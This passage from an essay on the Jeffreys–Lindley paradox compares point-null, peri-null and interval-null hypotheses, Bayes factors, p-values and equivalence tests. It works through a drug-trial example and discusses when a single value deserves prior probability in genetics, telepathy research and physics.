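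They acknowledge that the evidence for H0 no longer grows without bound, but argue that this leaves the conflict "qualitatively intact". The bound is small in their own examples, though. With σ = 1, they give H1 a variance of 1 and H0 a variance of 0.1 in one case and 0.05 in the other. The limit on the Bayes factor in favor of H0 is √(g1/g0), where g0 and g1 are their symbols for the two variances. This is 3.2 in the first case and 4.5 in the second, so the probability of H0 can't rise from 50% to more than 76% or 82%. The significance test and the Bayes factor do point in opposite directions here, but the conflict is much weaker than Lindley's.

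The same argument appears in a dispute over the Full Bayesian Significance Test, which uses a continuous prior. This test adds up the posterior probability of all values whose posterior density is lower than θ0's. With a flat prior and z = 1.96, the total is 5% at every sample size, like the p-value. Alexander Ly and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers objected that the test suffers from the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, and Riko Kelter replied that their criticism presupposed a point mass. Ly and Wagenmakers answered in *Measure-Theoretic Musings Cannot Salvage the Full Bayesian Significance Test* that the key parts of their criticism still hold if a peri-null or an interval replaces the point.

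### How far the conflict goes

To see whether a peri-null can produce Lindley's stronger contrast, we can use a narrower peak than the ones in their illustrations. For the drug trial, where σ is 10 mm, we make H0 a normal peak with g = 0.2 mm (0.02σ) and H1 a normal distribution with τ = 10 mm (1σ). Under H0, there is then a 95% probability that the change is less than 0.4 mm in either direction. The table compares this peak with a point mass on zero when z = 1.96.

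| Patients | Standard error | BF01, narrow peak | BF01, point mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 mm | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 mm | 30 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 mm | 50 | 147 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.001 mm | 50 | 1,465 |

With 100 patients, the peak is a fifth of a standard error wide, so it makes little difference whether H0 is a peak or a point. With 10,000 patients, the average change is 0.196 mm, which is unusual if the true effect is exactly zero but typical if the effect comes from a peak 0.2 mm wide. The evidence for the peak is therefore twice as strong as for the point.

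This advantage has a limit. The Bayes factor for the peak against H1 equals the Bayes factor for the point against H1 multiplied by the Bayes factor for the peak against the point. With z = 1.96, the Bayes factor for the peak against the point is at most 2.1, the inverse of the minimum of 0.47 for normal alternatives. It falls below 1 once the peak is more than about 6.4 standard errors wide, which happens here at about 104,000 patients.

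In larger samples, both prior densities are practically constant over the values that fit the data, so adding patients lowers the average likelihood under H0 and H1 at the same rate. The Bayes factor therefore approaches τ/g = 50, the ratio of the two densities' heights at zero.

With even prior odds, a Bayes factor of 50 gives H0 a posterior probability of 98%. Wagenmakers and Ly are therefore right that the strong contrast can occur without a point mass, and with a narrow enough peak the conflict is as sharp as in Lindley's example. With the peak, H0 even reaches 95% sooner, at about 4,100 patients, compared with Lovric's figure of 16,816 for a point mass and the same alternative.

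But the limiting claim fails for a narrow peak. Lindley's posterior probability tends to 1 however small c is, whereas a peak with a prior probability of 1% can never reach a posterior probability above 34%. For a result significant at 5%, the strong contrast requires c to be more than about 28%. For a result significant at 1%, the posterior probability of H0 would have to reach 99%, which is impossible from even odds because the limit is 98% for every value of z.

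A narrower peak would allow a smaller c. With c at 1%, H0 can still reach 95% if H1 is more than 1,881 times as wide as H0, which here means a peak narrower than about 0.005 mm. So for any small prior probability and any significance level, some continuous peak produces the strong contrast. With a point mass, a single prior distribution under H0 works for all of them.

### The exact condition for the limit

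The limit of τ/g is a special case of a more general bound. If H0's density is never more than K times H1's density at the same value of θ, then multiplying both by the likelihood and averaging over θ shows that the average likelihood under H0 is at most K times that under H1. The Bayes factor in favour of H0 therefore can't exceed K, whatever the data and the sample size. For two normal distributions centred on θ0, the ratio of the densities is largest at θ0, where it equals τ/g. Even if a billion patients showed an average change of exactly zero, the odds on the peri-null could rise at most fiftyfold.

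Lindley's limit returns only if the ratio of H0's density to H1's grows without bound as θ approaches θ0. This doesn't require a point mass, because a density can rise to infinity at θ0 without giving θ0 itself any probability.

For example, let H0 have a density proportional to 1/√|θ| within 0.4 mm of zero, and keep the normal alternative with τ = 10 mm. With z = 1.96, the Bayes factor in favour of H0 is 27 with 10,000 patients, 87 with a million and 274 with 100 million. It keeps growing like n^(1/4), so the posterior probability of H0 tends to 1 for any c above zero, but very slowly. If c is 1%, that probability reaches 95% only after about 220 billion patients, compared with 165 million if H0 is a point mass.

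The general proof resembles the one for a point mass. For any number K, there is a region around θ0 where H0's density is at least K times H1's, so that region contributes at least K times as much to H0's average likelihood as to H1's. Outside the region, the likelihood falls exponentially as n grows. If H0's density stays above some positive value near θ0, H0's average likelihood falls no faster than 1/√n, so the contribution from outside eventually becomes negligible. The Bayes factor therefore eventually exceeds any number smaller than K, and since K can be as large as we like, it grows without limit.

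Lowering H1's density at the null value has the same effect as raising H0's. Suppose H0 is the ordinary normal peak with g = 0.2 mm, but H1's density is proportional to θ² from −10 to +10 mm, and so is zero at θ = 0. A just significant result then gives a Bayes factor in favor of H0 of about 17,000 with 10,000 patients and about 2.7 million with a million patients. In large samples the Bayes factor grows in proportion to n, even though neither density is infinite anywhere.

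The condition thus requires H0 to be infinitely more concentrated than H1 near θ0. A point mass at θ0 always meets it if H1 has no point mass there. Lovric traces the paradox to the probability placed on a single point, which is the simplest way to meet the condition but not the only one. For ordinary priors with finite, positive densities at θ0, Lindley was right that the limit requires a point mass.

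Clarke offers another example that is meant to avoid a point null. One hypothesis says that two measurements have the same unknown mean, and the other says that each has its own. The hypothesis of equal means still puts all its probability on one exact value, zero, for the difference between the means, even though it corresponds to a line rather than a point in the plane of possible pairs of means. The example therefore doesn't show that a continuous prior is enough. Clarke also states that the Bayes factor always favours equal means, but his formula doesn't imply this. If both prior standard deviations are 1 and the measurements are 3 and −3, the Bayes factor favours different means by about 78 to 1.

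### Two different null hypotheses

The p-values so far all come from tests of whether θ is exactly θ0, but the peri-null allows small departures from θ0. With a million patients and z = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.039 mm. The significance test rejects an effect of exactly zero, and the Bayes factor favours the hypothesis that the effect is at most a few tenths of a millimetre. Both results are consistent with a very small positive effect.

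A Bayesian with two continuous priors gives zero probability to θ being exactly zero, and so already agrees that it isn't. Rice (2024), in *Discussion of Campbell & Gustafson*, traces the paradox mainly to the difference between asking whether a point mass is "true" and asking whether the data would be surprising under the null. With a peri-null, the Bayesian no longer asks whether θ equals a single value.

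Campbell and Gustafson explain that the posterior probability of a peri-null concerns the process that produced θ, not the values θ might have. In their example, σ is 1, θ is normally distributed with variance 0.02 under H0 and 1 under H1, and the one-sided p-value is held at 0.05. As the sample grows, the probability of H0 rises towards 87.6%. The probability that θ is below zero, averaged over both hypotheses, falls from 16% with 10 observations to 5%, the same as the p-value, with 10,000.

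The difference from a point mass is clearest in the drug trial with a million patients. With even prior odds and the 0.2 mm peak, the researcher is 98% sure of H0 and 97.5% sure that the drug raises blood pressure. These beliefs are consistent because half of the peak lies above zero. With a point mass, the researcher would be more than 99% sure that the drug does nothing, and the probability that it raises blood pressure would be 0.7%.

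The peri-null also removes an objection by the statistician José Bernardo, which Wagenmakers and Ly quote. Bernardo found it hard to accept a procedure that wrongly favors H0 whenever the true effect is about one standard error from θ0 in a large sample. Accepting H0 there is an error if H0 means that the effect is exactly θ0, but it is correct if H0 also includes effects close to θ0.

J. L. Cherry raised the issue of which hypothesis each side tests in a comment on Wagenmakers and Ly's article. Cherry argues, according to Campbell and Gustafson's *Rejoinder*, that the Bayesian and frequentist answers do not diverge if a narrow distribution replaces the point null, provided that one asks the same question with both approaches. The *Archive for History of Exact Sciences* published the comment in an exchange, *The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox* (Gray, Cherry and colleagues, 2023), together with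 Wagenmakers and Ly's response, *Reply to the Comment by J. L. Cherry* (2023).

We can also calculate the p-value under the peri-null itself, where the sample mean has a standard deviation of √(g² + s²) instead of s. For the data in the table, which are just significant against an effect of exactly zero, the p-value against the 0.2 mm peak is 0.055 with 100 patients, 0.38 with 10,000 and 0.92 with a million. So the Bayes factors of 30 and 50 in favour of H0 no longer conflict with a significant result. The strong contrast at 4,100 patients also disappears, because the p-value against the peak is 0.23.

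This doesn't remove every disagreement, because other data can be barely significant against the peak. In a very large trial, that happens when the average change is 1.96 × 0.2, or about 0.39 mm. The Bayes factor still favours H0, by 6.6 with 10,000 patients and 7.3 with a million. An effect of 0.39 mm is in the tail of the peak, but it is even less likely under H1 because H1 spreads its probability so widely.

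This Bayes factor levels off as the sample grows, unlike the one for a point mass. Once the trial has measured the effect precisely, more patients add almost nothing, because the only question left is which of two distributions a single known effect came from. When z measures the distance from the peak in this way, the Bayes factor has the same formula as for a point mass, but with a smaller number of patients. A trial with 10,000 patients is equivalent to a point-null trial with about 2,000, and no trial, however large, is equivalent to one with more than (τ/g)² − 1, or 2,499. Cherry's claim, as Campbell and Gustafson summarise it, is therefore correct if "diverge" means moving apart without limit, though it would be wrong if the claim meant that the two answers agree.

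The remaining disagreement can be as large as Lindley's. If H0 and H1 start out equally probable and H1 is more than about 130 times as wide as H0, a result with p = 0.05 against the peri-null gives H0 a posterior probability of 95% or more in a large enough sample. With g = 0.05 mm and τ = 10 mm, for instance, this happens in a trial with about 29,000 patients and an average change of 0.15 mm. This supports Wagenmakers and Ly better than their own illustrations do, because the p-value and the posterior probability now concern the same continuous hypothesis, which answers the objection that the two sides are testing different ones.

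Campbell and Gustafson warn that the choice of a peri-null's width is rather subjective. How much the choice matters depends on the sample size. If the average change in the drug trial is 1.96 standard errors from zero, halving the peak's width from 0.2 to 0.1 mm changes the Bayes factor for H0 from 1.6 to 1.5 with 100 patients, but from 50 to 98 with a million. Someone who regards the null hypothesis as a hazily defined small region can therefore leave its width vague in the small trial, but not in the large one, where the Bayes factor is roughly inversely proportional to the width.

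## Testing an interval instead of a point

A researcher can avoid a vague region around the null value by stating in advance how small an effect has to be to count as none. Under an interval null hypothesis, θ lies within a stated distance δ of the null value:

H0: |θ − θ0| ≤ δ

H1: |θ − θ0| > δ

In the drug trial, a doctor who doesn't care about changes of half a millimetre or less might set δ at 0.5 mm. H0 then covers every effect from −0.5 to 0.5 mm, and H1 covers only effects outside that range.

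A peri-null's peak fades out gradually, without the edges of an interval, and H1 also allows the values under the peak. Even someone who knew that the effect was exactly 0.1 mm could therefore not be certain which hypothesis was true. This is why the Bayes factor for the 0.2 mm peak could never exceed 50. With an interval null, anyone who knew θ would know which hypothesis was true, and the evidence for H0 has no upper limit.

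### Material significance

The idea is older than Lindley's article. In 1938 the statistician Joseph Berkson complained that the chi-square test, which compares observed counts with expected ones, tends to give a small p-value when the counts are large. Rao and Lovric (2016), in *Testing Point Null Hypothesis of a Normal Mean and the Truth*, quote his conclusion that a test whose result one knows beforehand "is no test at all".

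Hodges and Lehmann, in *Testing the Approximate Validity of Statistical Hypotheses* (1954), distinguished statistical significance from material significance and modified several standard tests to detect the latter. One of their tests checks whether the means of two normal populations differ by more than a stated amount.

Lindley cited their article in 1957. He accepted that researchers often want to know only whether a null hypothesis is approximately true, for example whether a treatment has little or no effect, and that such cases are perhaps more common. He set them aside because he thought that in his own examples, genetics and telepathy, the null value differed fundamentally from every other value, however close. His claim that concentrating prior probability on the null value is essential therefore did not apply to interval hypotheses.

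Rao and Lovric want the interval to become the standard null hypothesis, mainly because they think point nulls are almost never true. They call this approach the "Hodges-Lehmann paradigm". They reject the idea that "θ = θ0" can stand for a vaguely defined small region, and argue that anyone who means a region should state its bounds.

### The same data under a flat prior

Suppose that δ is 0.5 mm, or 0.05σ, and that the prior for θ is completely flat, with no concentration anywhere. The posterior probability that θ lies in the interval is then

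P(|θ| ≤ δ | data) = Φ[(δ − x̄)/s] − Φ[(−δ − x̄)/s]

The table gives this probability for trials with z = 1.96, so the p-value for an effect of exactly zero is always 0.05. The last two columns contain p-values from two tests of the interval.

| Patients | Average change | Posterior probability that θ is within 0.5 mm of zero | p-value against the interval null | p-value of the equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
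| 100 | 1.96 mm | 0.065 | 0.079 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 mm | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.196 mm | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

With 10,000 patients, a significance test rejects "no effect" at the 5% level, and the posterior probability of "no effect worth mentioning" is 99.9%. These results concern different hypotheses, so they only look like Lindley's paradox without a point mass. An effect of 0.2 mm is greater than zero but less than 0.5 mm. The Bayesian with the flat prior also accepts both conclusions, with 97.5% probability that the drug raises blood pressure and 99.9% probability that the change is no more than 0.5 mm in either direction.

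A fair comparison needs a p-value for the interval itself. H0 now contains many values of θ, so this p-value is the largest probability, under any of them, of a sample mean at least as far from zero as the observed one. The maximum occurs at the edges, ±0.5 mm. With 10,000 patients, the average change of 0.196 mm is well inside the interval, so the p-value is 0.999 and the test gives no reason to reject H0. In all three trials, the p-value is close to the posterior probability of H0.

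### Equivalence tests

A small trial can easily fail to reject the interval null even when the effect is large, so a large p-value doesn't show that the effect is negligible. With 100 patients, the p-value is 0.079, which is not significant at 5%, although the drug could plausibly raise blood pressure by 3 mmHg.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by starting from the assumption that the effect is at least as large as δ. The researcher has to reject that assumption to conclude that the effect is negligible. The usual version, which D. J. Schuirmann described in 1987, consists of two one-sided tests. The first tests whether θ is δ or more, and the second whether it is −δ or less. The researcher concludes that θ lies between −δ and δ only if both tests are significant, so the result depends on the larger p-value. At the 5% level, this is equivalent to checking whether the 90%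 confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and δ.

With 100 patients, the 90% interval runs from 0.3 to 3.6 mm and the equivalence test is far from significant. With 1,000, it runs from 0.1 to 1.1 mm and the result is still inconclusive. With 10,000, it runs from 0.03 to 0.36 mm, so the test and the posterior probability both support the conclusion that θ is inside the tested interval.

The equivalence test and the posterior probability of the interval agree because one-sided p-values match posterior probabilities under a flat prior. The test's two p-values are the posterior probabilities that θ is above δ and that it is below −δ. If z stays at 1.96, the test becomes significant at about 5,200 patients, the same sample size at which the posterior probability of the interval reaches 95%.

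### Lovric's case for dissolving the paradox

Lovric (2019), in *On the Authentic Notion, Relevance, and Solution of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, compares the point mass to a black hole that swallows any evidence against the null hypothesis. As support, Lovric points to one-sided tests, where Bayesians don't need a point mass and there is no general conflict with p-values. The article lists eight possible responses to the paradox, including giving up p-values and giving up Bayes factors. Lovric rejects both because each requires either frequentists or Bayesians to concede, and prefers to stop testing point nulls.

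The article also contains simulations of how often the conflict occurs. In one, the null hypothesis is that women in New Zealand have a mean height of exactly 170 cm, with a standard deviation of 3 cm. The true mean was 170.007 cm, and each sample had a million women. In 550 of 1,000 samples, the significance test rejected the null hypothesis at the 5% level while the Bayes factor supported it. The true mean differed from the null value by 0.07 mm, about the thickness of a hair. With an interval null that ignored differences below 1 mm, both methods would have given the same result in every sample.

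The figure of 550 depends on a difference chosen to suit the sample size. In a sample of a million women, 0.07 mm is 2.3 standard errors, but in a sample of ten million it would be 7.4 standard errors, and both methods would nearly always reject 170 cm.

In *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is*, Lovric works out the Bayes factor when H0 is an interval. With z fixed, the sample mean shrinks toward zero as the sample grows and ends up deep inside the interval. Every value under H1 is then many standard errors away, so the average likelihood under H1 falls exponentially. If H0's probability is spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5 mm and H1's evenly over the rest of the range from −10 to +10 mm, the Bayes factor in favour of H0 is 1.3 with 100 patients, 10 with 1,000 and about 16,000 with 10,000. With a million patients it is about 10⁵⁰⁴, compared with 117 for a point null.

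The Bayesian thus supports H0 far more strongly than in Lindley's example. Lovric argues that the frequentist now supports H0 too, because the equivalence test also concludes that the effect is negligible. Lovric calls this a dissolution of the paradox because testing an interval changes the question without changing either method.

An experiment on extrasensory perception shows the same pattern in real data. It produced 52,263,471 successes in 104,490,000 trials, where chance would give one half. The success rate was 50.018%, or 3.6 standard errors above chance. Lovric reports a p-value of 0.0003, but a Bayes factor with a uniform alternative that favours chance by 12 to 1. In *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, Wijayatunga (2025) proposes treating every rate from 49.95% to 50.05% as equal to one half. The 99% confidence interval, from 50.005% to 50.030%, lies entirely in that range, and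 an equivalence test gives a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

Wijayatunga's rule is too loose. Unlike an equivalence test, it accepts the null hypothesis if the confidence interval merely overlaps the acceptable range. In the drug trial with 100 patients, the 99% interval runs from −0.6 to 4.5 mm, which overlaps the acceptable range of −0.5 to 0.5 mm. The rule would lead us to conclude that the drug is ineffective, even though the data are also consistent with a change of 4 mm.

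### Results at the edge of the interval

Lovric's argument has a gap. As n grows, it keeps the result just significant against an effect of exactly zero, which is no longer the null hypothesis. A fair repeat of Lindley's comparison needs a result that is just significant against the interval. In a large trial, that is a sample mean 1.645 standard errors beyond an edge of the interval. With 10,000 patients, that mean is 0.66 mm.

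Under the flat prior, the posterior probability of the interval still agrees with the p-value, and both are 5%. The interval's far edge is too distant to affect either number, so the test is effectively one-sided.

But Lovric lets H0 and H1 have separate priors, and a researcher may want to give each a probability of ½. In the drug trial, half of the probability then covers 1 mm and the other half covers 19 mm, which makes the prior density 19 times as high just inside the edge as just outside. The posterior odds on H0 are

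19 × 0.05/0.95 = 1

so a result that is significant at 5% against the interval leaves the probability of H0 at 50%. It stays there however large the trial is, so Lindley's limiting claim fails. The strong contrast is still possible, though. It requires the density inside the edge to be at least 361 times the density outside, which happens here if δ is less than about 0.028 mm. Both methods are then testing the same interval, with a p-value of 0.05 on one side and a posterior probability of at least 95% on the other.

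An interval null removes the conflict completely when the prior density doesn't jump at the interval's edges. In *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses*, Robert (2022) says the reason for using an interval is that it allows a single prior for the whole problem, even an improper one. But the researcher then can't choose the probability of H0 separately. A uniform prior from −10 to +10 mm gives the interval from −0.5 to +0.5 mm a probability of 5%, which someone who thinks the drug probably does nothing would find much too low.

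Conflicts at the edge of the interval should be rare in large samples. They occur only when the sample mean falls within a few standard errors of δ, and the chance of that tends to zero as n grows unless the true effect is exactly δ.

### Choosing δ

Lovric concedes that δ has to come from knowledge of the subject, and the summary of Lovric's encyclopedia article *Resolution of the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox via Interval Null Hypotheses* calls the choice non-trivial. But Lovric argues that δ has a meaning for scientists, as the smallest effect of practical importance, whereas the width of the prior under H1 is arbitrary.

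The choice of δ can decide the outcome. With 1,000 patients and an average change of 0.62 mm, the flat prior gives the interval a posterior probability of 9% if δ is 0.2 mm, 35% if it is 0.5 mm and 89% if it is 1 mm. The equivalence test is significant for any δ above 1.14 mm. The researcher has to fix δ before seeing the data, because otherwise a company that wanted to show that a drug had no side effect on blood pressure could look at the results and then argue for 1.2 mm.

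A better argument for preferring δ to the width of the alternative is that the influence of δ usually fades as the sample grows, while the width of the alternative in a point-null test continues to matter at any sample size. With 10,000 patients and an average change of 0.196 mm, a δ of 0.5 mm and a δ of 1 mm both give posterior probabilities above 99.8%. Two people with different values of δ will eventually agree unless the true effect lies between those values, in which case they disagree about whether an effect of that size matters.

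### Intervals narrower than the standard error

An interval can also be so narrow that it is indistinguishable from a point given the data, which is the case described by the left-hand inequality in Cousins's three-scale condition. Suppose that δ is 0.005 mm and the trial has 26,400 patients, giving a standard error of 0.06 mm. If half the prior probability is spread over the interval and the other half over the rest of the range from −10 to +10 mm, a just significant result gives a Bayes factor of 19 in favour of H0, the same as for a point mass. The posterior probability of H0 is 95%, while the p-value against the interval is 0.051.

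The equivalence test cannot show equivalence here because its 90% confidence interval is 0.2 mm wide and cannot fit into a range of 0.01 mm, whatever the sample mean. For the interval to fit, the trial would need almost 11 million patients even if the average change were exactly zero, and about 52 million if z stayed at 1.96.

For any fixed δ, the Bayesian and equivalence tests agree once the trial is large enough, as Lovric argues. But for any fixed trial, Lindley's contrast reappears if the interval is narrow enough and has half the prior probability. The contrast depends on that prior probability, since under the flat prior the interval of 0.005 mm has a posterior probability of only 1%.

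A blood pressure change of 0.005 mmHg is too small to matter, so a sensible δ would be larger and would avoid the problem in a trial of this size. With 100 patients, the problem can remain because even 0.5 mmHg is only half a standard error.

### Questions about an exact value

Sometimes no δ is small enough to ignore. In the experiment on extrasensory perception, both methods put the success rate within 0.05 percentage points of one half. That is enough of an answer for someone who hoped to make money from the ability, but not for someone who wanted to know whether it exists, because even two extra successes in every 10,000 trials would be a major discovery. The p-value of 0.0003 and the Bayes factor of 12 still support opposite conclusions about whether the ability exists.

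Particle physics has similar cases. According to *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, physicists often give real credence to null hypotheses at a precision far beyond what they can measure, and a tiny but precisely measured effect can reveal physics at energies that no accelerator reaches. An interval wide enough to make the two methods agree might contain the effect physicists are looking for.

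Lovric replies that no finite data set can meaningfully answer whether θ is exactly θ0. Data can't distinguish zero from a sufficiently small effect, but they also can't distinguish an effect just below δ from one just above it. In Haldane's primroses, the exact value of one half also has a physical meaning, because it is the proportion of cross-overs for genes on different chromosomes. Two genes far apart on the same chromosome might have a proportion of 49%. An interval null from 48% to 52% would include both cases, so a geneticist who accepted it still wouldn't know whether the genes shared a chromosome.

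## When a single value deserves prior probability

Lindley's result is a paradox only if a point mass is sometimes reasonable, so he needed cases like the primroses, where an exact value has a physical meaning. He started from Leonard Savage's theorem that anyone whose choices satisfy a few mild axioms must act as if they had a prior distribution. But the axioms allow a smooth density as well as a prior with a point mass, so the point mass needs a separate justification.

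The dispute over that argument conflates three questions: whether θ could equal θ0 exactly, whether an experiment with imperfect instruments could test for exact equality, and whether the prior mass must represent a belief or can be a device for choosing a model.

### Linkage and telepathy

In Lindley's first example, θ is the proportion of cross-overs between two genes, which is exactly ½ if they lie on different chromosomes. Suppose there are k chromosomes of equal length and a gene is equally likely to lie anywhere along them. The second gene then has a 1/k chance of being on the same chromosome as the first, so the prior mass on θ = ½ is (k − 1)/k. With twelve chromosomes, this gives Haldane's 11/12, or about 92%.

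If the lengths differ, the mass is 1 minus the sum of the chromosomes' squared shares of the total length. Making one of the twelve chromosomes three times as long as each of the others lowers the mass only to 90%. Lindley thought the exact figure mattered less than the special position of ½, the value that holds for most pairs of genes.

The prior probability c affects how soon the strong contrast appears. Take Haldane's alternative, spread evenly from 0 to ½, and a count of cross-overs that is just significant at 5%. With 830 seedlings, that means about 387 cross-overs instead of the expected 415, and the probability that the genes lie on different chromosomes is 95%. Most of that 95% comes from the prior, since the data only raise the odds from 11:1 to 19:1. With c = ½, it would take about 100,000 seedlings for a just-significant count to give the same probability.

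Genetic linkage is the best case for a point mass, because a geneticist could check the prior probability by picking many pairs of genes at random. About eleven in twelve should be unlinked. That figure would be too high for a pair that someone tested because they already suspected linkage.

Lindley's other example was telepathy. He said the prior mass on a success rate of one in five should equal one's belief that the subject has no telepathic powers. He found this example less convincing than the genetic one because people have prejudices about extrasensory perception. But Soal's records showed that things other than telepathy can also move the rate away from one in five. Someone who is certain that telepathy doesn't exist, but thinks there is a 5% chance that something went wrong with the procedure, should put 95% on one in five, not 100%.

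### Whether singling out a value is evidence for it

Lindley also gave a general argument, which he credited to Jeffreys, that if someone has singled out θ0 for testing, this is evidence that the value is special and therefore likely to be true. The argument assumes that the values people choose to test are true more often than other values.

No evidence can raise a prior probability of zero, so evidence that singles out a value can increase a point mass there but can't create one. In Jeffreys's system, the point mass comes from a postulate he developed with Wrinch, that simple laws have prior probabilities above zero.

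In the 1948 edition of *Theory of Probability*, Jeffreys says that the suggestion that a parameter is zero gives some reason to presume it is fairly small, and he uses this to justify a finite width for the alternative. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) points to a passage in his next chapter that makes the condition explicit, presuming that the parameter is probably small if it isn't zero. This presumption supports a narrower alternative, which weakens the paradox, but it doesn't justify putting prior mass on zero.

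The fact that a value is being tested does not generally justify giving it prior probability, because statistical software routinely tests every regression coefficient against zero, whether or not anyone thinks zero is plausible. Casella and Berger (1987), in *Testing Precise Hypotheses*, even argue that a researcher's choice to test a variable suggests the null is unlikely, since a researcher who thought the variable very likely to be irrelevant would probably not have included it in the experiment.

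Physicists also test values they don't believe. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* describes a search at Fermilab for top quarks produced singly. The null hypothesis was that this never happens, although the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, predicted that it does. Physicists wanted to learn the production rate, and few of them took the null hypothesis seriously.

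Jeffreys didn't apply the rule everywhere either. He wrote that crop varieties will generally differ in yield, and that the question in a trial is whether the differences are large enough to interest a farmer. No theory implies that two varieties should have the same yield, even though zero is as easy to single out there as in astronomy. So it is the reason for singling out a value, such as a law or mechanism that implies it, that can justify the prior mass.

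### Exact values in physics

The physicist Philip Anderson made this kind of argument in 1992, when he discussed claims of a "fifth force" in addition to the four known ones. He argued that if we assume from the start that the force exists and only measure its strength and range, we give its absence an infinitesimal probability. He proposed giving its absence a finite probability, such as ½, and spreading the rest over the possible strengths and ranges.

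Cousins gives the example of the photon's mass, for which a physicist puts most of the prior probability on exactly zero. The photon is massless in standard electromagnetic theory, so a mass of zero is different in kind from a very small one. The economist and statistician Arnold Zellner likewise called physical laws such as E = mc² point hypotheses, and objected to ruling out such hypotheses in advance as unrealistic.

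Other null hypotheses in physics are only nearly exact. Until 1976, physicists took the Standard Model to imply that protons never decay. Then Gerard 't Hooft found a mechanism that allows decay, but his formula for the rate contains a factor of about 10⁻¹⁸⁷. No experiment could distinguish such a rate from zero, so a point mass at zero is still an excellent approximation, even though the theory predicts a nonzero rate.

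Cousins expects future theories to contain the Standard Model as a limiting case, as relativity contains Newton's mechanics, and says physicists regard the model as true in that sense. Being true in that sense doesn't justify believing that a predicted value is exact. Newton's formula for kinetic energy in terms of momentum is correct in the limit of low speeds, but for a car at 30 metres per second it is still wrong by a few parts in 10¹⁵. Confidence that a law is a correct limit supports a prior with a very narrow peak around the law's predictions, but a point mass requires also believing that a particular prediction, such as a massless photon, is exactly right.

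### Null hypotheses that nobody believes

Edwards, Lindman and Savage wrote in 1963 that in typical applications the null hypothesis is "known by all concerned to be false from the outset". They cited Berkson, whose complaint about large samples rests on the same premise. They thought a test of a point null was unlikely to be appropriate unless the null deserved special initial credence.

In a comment printed with Casella and Berger's, the statistician Joseph Kadane described the work that led him to this view. He had helped to test a sociological theory about how often people speak in group discussions, and the data differed from the theory at a significance level of one in a million. When he and his colleagues plotted the two together, the fit looked reasonable but not impressive. Later, at the Center for Naval Analyses, he saw a draft report whose conclusion was that a machine worked no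 differently in the field than in the laboratory. The machine had been tested in the field only five times, because each test cost a million dollars, and it had worked about 75% as well there. In both cases the sample size determined the test result, and Kadane had no special belief in the null hypothesis.

After about fifteen years of looking for a null hypothesis he could seriously believe, Kadane found one. An astrologer claimed she could tell from birthdates who was likely to have a drug problem. Kadane sent her a shuffled list of birthdates of patients in a drug treatment programme and people without drug problems. She rated a random patient above a random member of the other group 48.5% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Even in this case, Kadane found the estimate more informative than a test. Berger and Delampady recalled a videotape in which Jeffreys called Bayesian significance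 tests his most important contribution to statistics, and remarked that Kadane and Jeffreys had apparently worked on very different problems.

Stephen Vardeman made a stronger claim. He wrote that competent scientists treat their own theories as "convenient fictions" and so give them small or zero prior probability. He argued that nobody asked to sketch their beliefs about the speed of light would draw a curve with a spike at one value. But there was never a reason for a spike there, because no theory predicted the number of metres light travels in a second. (That number has been exact by definition since 1983.) The photon's mass is a fairer test of his claim, and many physicists would draw a spike at zero.

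The objection is more convincing in the social sciences, where few theories predict exact values. Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin wrote in 1995 that realistic priors in social science have no mass at zero. Adrian Raftery replied that social scientists are prepared to act as if their priors had mass there, since they often think an effect may be small. His reply supports putting mass at zero as a practice more than as a statement of belief, because someone who thinks an effect may be small needn't think it may be zero.

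Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau, in Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance Part IX*, think critics overstate how rarely nulls are exactly true. They borrow an example from the statistician Jerome Cornfield, who in 1966 considered whisky as a cure for snake bite. Alcohol affects the body in many ways, so an effect of exactly zero on mortality is doubtful. Their own variation, the claim that single malts cure snake bite and blends don't, is a better example of a plausible null because it is hard to think of any mechanism for even a small difference. An exact zero is most plausible where the proposed cause has no way of affecting the outcome, as when birthdate is proposed as a cause of drug problems.

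Some defend significance tests while accepting that exact nulls are never true. A comment under Replication Index's *Why Gelman is Wrong About Null Hypothesis Testing* (2025) argues that the significance level still controls errors about an effect's sign. If θ is never exactly zero, a two-sided 5% test picks the wrong direction at most 2.5% of the time. The test then has a purpose without a point mass, but a significant result is no longer evidence against a hypothesis anyone believes, so Lindley's conflict doesn't arise.

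### Testing an exact value with imperfect instruments

Even if θ could be exactly zero, an experiment might be unable to test whether it is. In *Testing Precise Hypotheses*, Berger and Delampady (1987) accept that exact null hypotheses make sense as ideas, but point out that real measurements almost always have a small unknown bias ε. The observations then centre on θ + ε, so observations centred on zero show only that θ equals −ε, which is close to zero. Berger and Delampady didn't think this mattered much in practice, because one can treat the null hypothesis as exact if the bias is small enough.

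"Small enough" means small compared with the standard error, which shrinks as the sample grows while the bias stays the same. Suppose the blood-pressure monitors in the drug trial have an unknown bias, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 mm. This blurs the null hypothesis just as the 0.2 mm peak did, so against the same normal alternative the Bayes factor in favour of "no effect" again can't exceed about 50. Lindley's limit therefore requires both a point mass and a bias that vanishes or becomes known as the sample grows.

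Cousins replies that Berger and Delampady overlook the difference between a law and the apparatus used to test it. Whether a parameter in a law is zero remains a good question even if physicists have to answer it with an imperfect detector, and much of their skill goes into measuring the detector's errors. This distinction is a good reason to keep the point mass in the prior, but it doesn't remove the limit on how strong the evidence can get. Cousins himself notes that some systematic uncertainties eventually stop shrinking as data accumulate.

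Some designs avoid the problem by making the bias cancel. If researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo and use the same monitors for both groups, a monitor that reads too high raises both averages equally. If the drug does nothing and nobody knows who received it, the expected difference between the averages is exactly zero. Similarly, if the target cards are in a truly random order, someone without telepathy will be right one time in five on average, whatever their guessing habits.

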